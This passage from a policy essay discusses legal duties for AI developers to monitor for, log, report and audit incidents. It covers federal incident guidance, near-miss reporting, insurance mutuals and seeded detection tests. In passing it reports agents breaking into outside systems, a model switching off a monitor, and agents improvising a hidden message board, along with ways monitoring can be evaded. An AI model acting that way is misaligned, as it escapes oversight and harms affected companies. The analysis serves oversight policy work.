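A law can require companies to monitor for incidents, so that failing to look is itself a violation. American banks already have to monitor for money laundering. In October 2024, TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that 92% of its transaction volume had gone through without automatic monitoring for about six years, while executives held the budget down. The gap lasted that long even though federal examiners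 regularly inspect banks, and nobody regularly inspects AI developers' monitoring.

Airlines in the EU have a duty that more closely resembles searching the logs of agents. They have to run a monitoring program for their larger planes, in which software checks recorded flight data for events such as an approach that was too fast. The program covers ordinary flights, whether or not a pilot has reported a problem.

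An AI version would have to specify which training and test runs a developer monitors, who reviews the alerts and how long it keeps the records. If that period is too short, the evidence can be lost. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, investigators had no cockpit recording of the event because the recorder kept only two hours and had recorded over it. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months for systems it classes as high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic's fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026 and came to light in August.

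GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve. For a hacking test, a useful list would include the agents' instructions and reasoning, the commands they ran, their network traffic, and every alert with the name of the person who closed it. The cost of storage isn't a serious obstacle. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, and if each took up 10 megabytes, keeping them all would cost roughly $100,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Privacy is a stronger objection, because keeping customers' conversations for a long time creates a store of sensitive data that hackers or litigants might obtain. Privacy is much less of a concern in a developer's own training and testing, where most of the break-ins of 2026 happened.

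The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed measures so far for finding serious incidents. Its signatories commit to consider methods such as these:

- checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases
- making it easier for users and for businesses that build on the model to report what they see

These are mostly ways for a developer to learn about something that someone else has already noticed. The Code also requires monitoring after a model's release, and lists near-miss data among the patterns an incident report should cover. None of this guarantees that anyone will read the logs of an internal test.

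Developers could technically comply with a monitoring duty while avoiding its purpose. They could set the alert threshold so high that few events reach it, or move risky tests to a contractor that the law doesn't cover. They could also record everything and never read it, unless the law requires them to review the logs as well as keep them.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The federal guidance mentioned earlier on incidents in training and testing is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on October 16, 2026, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public disclosure. It uses the administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

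The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator set on the task or to preserve human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, don't count as uninstructed. A near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

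These definitions are far broader than the state laws' "critical safety incident". They would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and the takeover of the German wiki, as well as a model that switched off a monitor on a purely internal project. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that adopted this wording could leave out most of what happens inside its own systems.

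To detect incidents, the agencies advise developers to monitor for unexpected activity, and to validate and secure the monitors. They also advise developers to decide in advance what the signs of an incident are and how to score its severity, run drills, and open a reporting channel for affected outsiders. Finally, they advise developers to map the places where agents could persist or communicate without permission, a description that fits the message board OpenAI's agents improvised.

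The agencies ask for records, such as tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis, that would give an investigator most of what they need. According to Hoefer, developers should also strengthen their controls before the agents resume work. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) adds that executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should know the risks when they decide. When OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board.

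A developer can ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but a victim suing for negligence could cite it as evidence of what a careful developer does. Making the guidance binding now would be awkward because much of the detail is unfinished. The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and expect new technical methods to change how developers carry out the practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas where work continues.

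### Near misses and reports of nothing

The medical device rule also requires manufacturers to report one kind of near miss, a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses for AI, and wants the rules to cover training, testing and internal use.

Near misses should be much more common than incidents, so near-miss reports are useful for checking whether a developer is looking for incidents. A small developer might truthfully report no incidents in a year, but a large one that ran millions of agent sessions and reported no incidents or near misses would need to explain why.

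The weak point of such rules is how they define an incident. Agents constantly attempt actions that their controls block, so a rule that counted every blocked attempt would produce millions of reports. A rule that let the developer decide what counts would allow it to call everything a bug. A workable test might be whether one more failure would have let the agent reach an outside system or escape monitoring. Developers would still argue over cases, but logs can help resolve those disputes.

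Lawmakers could also require developers to report at fixed intervals, even when they have no incidents to report. Most American employers with more than ten workers must complete a yearly summary of work injuries, entering zeros if nobody was hurt, and an executive must certify that they reasonably believe it is correct and complete. An AI developer's report of no incidents would be useful only if it described how the developer had looked for them. The developer could include the number of agent runs, the share reviewed by people or software, how long any monitor was out of service, and how many serious alerts staff closed without further action.

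If periodic reports were required, a developer that now says nothing would have to state, over an executive's signature, that it looked for incidents and found none. If that statement were false, the authority could act on it without proving when the company learned of a particular incident. Arnold and Llerena add a more practical argument, that periodic reports, which METR has also argued for, save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that nobody suffers for having uncovered a problem.

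A developer could easily give an evasive, boilerplate answer on the form. "We reviewed all runs" could mean that engineers read them or that a simple filter scanned them once, so the form would have to require the developer to specify which.

### Audits and investigations

In the table, an audit makes looking for incidents worthwhile because it raises the chance that outsiders learn of one, whether or not the developer has looked. This works only if the auditors choose which raw logs to search. An auditor who only checks that the developer follows its own written policy would find little wrong with a developer whose policy is to review 1% of its runs.

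Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. According to CyberScoop, critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the two companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience tracing intrusions, but probably less experience working out why a model behaved as it did. Who chooses the auditor may matter more than which firm is chosen. If an authority assigned auditors, or at least stopped developers from replacing them at will, auditors would be under less pressure to please developers.

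Enforcing a "should have known" rule requires evidence of what a developer could have found and when, which an independent investigation can establish. Arnold and Llerena list questions that an authority might have asked OpenAI, including how long the breach went undetected, whether the company's own monitoring identified it, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company to the risk. They think authorities will need investigative powers because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter in a serious case.

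GovAI proposes making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require them. The authority would also have to set the scope of these investigations. OpenAI's agreement with its outside investigators excluded the company's own response, and a compulsory investigation on the same terms would reveal little about how the developer detects incidents.

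If the authority investigated only the incidents that developers reported, the prospect of an investigation would discourage them from reporting. The authority could avoid this by also investigating incidents that outsiders find, and by giving those priority.

GovAI's recommendation on attribution would help outsiders find more incidents. If an agent's traffic carried a reliable mark of its developer, a hacked company could identify the developer without waiting for an announcement. Hugging Face had to work from clues instead. The mark would raise a developer's risk from not knowing about an incident as much as its risk from not reporting one. However, an agent capable of falsifying records might also try to remove the mark.

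### Can insurers make developers look?

An insurer that pays for incidents has its own reasons to want them found early. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about a company's safeguards before covering it, require regular testing during the policy, and use what they learn from claims to improve their standards. Insurers can put such conditions in their contracts without waiting for legislation.

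So far, few insurers can do this. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention it, and an insurer that hasn't priced a risk is unlikely to ask how the customer monitors it. In one survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

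Insurance can also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. It reduces what the developer loses when an incident comes out, and many liability policies exclude incidents that the customer knew about before the policy began. A developer that searches its old logs just before buying insurance may find an incident whose losses it then has to bear itself. An insurer could remove this problem by requiring the search and agreeing to cover any incidents found, at a price.

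Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer, which the developers it covers would own. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Each developer would help to pay for the others' failures, so each would want the others to look. The argument is that courts are slow and poorly equipped for these cases, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers without any expert finding out what went wrong. (All three writers work for a company that underwrites AI risks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.)

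The closest precedent comes from American nuclear power. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company that made the reactor urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake in March 1979 and damaged the reactor beyond repair. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to inspect each plant and circulates lessons from incidents. Its ratings affect the premiums plants pay their mutual insurer.

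Safety at American plants improved a great deal in the following decades, though federal regulation tightened at the same time. Peer review also failed conspicuously at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Both federal inspectors and the institute's teams had visited the plant in the years before.

A mutual for AI would have other difficulties. Frontier developers compete directly, so sharing their failures would show rivals how their systems fail. Most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could share failures without losing customers to one another. With perhaps five members, one catastrophe could exhaust an AI mutual's fund, and each member would review the others knowing that they would soon review it.

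### How can a regulator tell who is looking?

Counting incidents is a bad way to judge a developer, because the one that searches hardest will usually have the highest count. When companies expect an authority or a customer to judge them by their count, some manipulate it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners in 2009, and more than a third reported pressure to give workers less treatment than they needed so that an injury would look minor or go unrecorded.

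Guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) suggests judging the ability to see incidents instead. It treats incidents as inevitable, calls for stronger detection as well as prevention, and includes observability, or how far people can see what a system is doing, among its evaluation criteria. That doesn't make observability easy to score, but three measures seem practical.

The first is detection delay, the time between an incident and the developer's recognition of it. Cybersecurity firms have tracked this for years. In Mandiant's annual reports, the median time that intruders spent in a victim's network fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, partly because attackers who demand a ransom announce themselves. For AI, a simple average could make a developer that searches its old logs look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose a developer finds three incidents a week after each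 occurred, then searches its old logs and finds a fourth that is seven months old. Its average delay is about 58 days. If another developer had the same four incidents but never found the old one, its average would be 7 days. The authority could avoid rewarding the second developer by leaving the results of voluntary searches out of the average.

The share of incidents that outsiders find first is harder for a developer to manipulate, because the developer can't stop a hacked company from noticing. Among Mandiant's clients, 94% of those breached in 2011 learned of the breach from someone else, compared with 57% in 2024. For AI, the share is meaningful only for incidents that involved outside systems, because outsiders couldn't have found the rest. It will also fluctuate a lot while there are few incidents.

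The most informative measure is a seeded test, in which an auditor plants a fake incident and checks whether the developer's staff find it. Airports test baggage screeners this way. X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, and supervisors see how many each screener catches. At an AI developer, the auditor could add a forged transcript to the logs or have an agent take a forbidden but harmless action.

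Seeded tests estimate d, the chance that a search finds an incident, which can then be used to estimate how many incidents a developer had from the number it found. If a developer finds 16 of 20 planted incidents and 8 real ones, it probably had about 10 real ones. A developer that finds 2 of 20 planted incidents and 2 real ones may have had about 20, even though it found fewer. Twenty planted incidents give only a rough estimate of d (finding 16 is consistent with a true rate of about 56% to 94%), and the test is fair only if planted incidents are as hard to find as real ones.

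Developers might also learn to recognize the tests and give them special treatment. American medical laboratories are tempted to do the same with the samples that outside examiners send them, so federal rules require them to handle those samples exactly like patients' samples and forbid them to send the samples to another laboratory for checking. An AI authority would need similar rules and would have to keep monitoring staff from knowing when a test was under way.

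### What looking costs, and what to do with false alarms

A thorough search produces far more alerts than incidents. Anthropic's filters flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reviewing each for five minutes would occupy nearly 400 people for a year. Developers therefore use AI for most of the review. According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read.

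That makes looking affordable, but the AI reviewers may not be trustworthy, especially when a company uses one version of a model to check another. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI systems alone. People could also read the transcripts the AI reviewer flagged and a random sample of those it cleared. If a sample of 3,000 cleared transcripts contained no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the cleared transcripts contained one. Out of 481 million transcripts, that could still leave hundreds of thousands with incidents, so although sampling can expose an unreliable reviewer, it can't show that the reviewer caught every incident.

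False alarms also take up the authority's time if developers pass them on. American banks, casinos, money transfer companies and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how large fines for missing a suspicious transaction can lead banks to report nearly everything, until the reports no longer help investigators tell which cases matter.

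A duty to look needn't have this effect if it is separate from the duty to report. The developer would have to review its alerts and record why it closed each serious one, but it would keep those records itself, and the authority would inspect a sample. Under this arrangement, an inspector might have asked OpenAI's staff why they closed such an alert on June 27, when they advised that the hacking test could go on.
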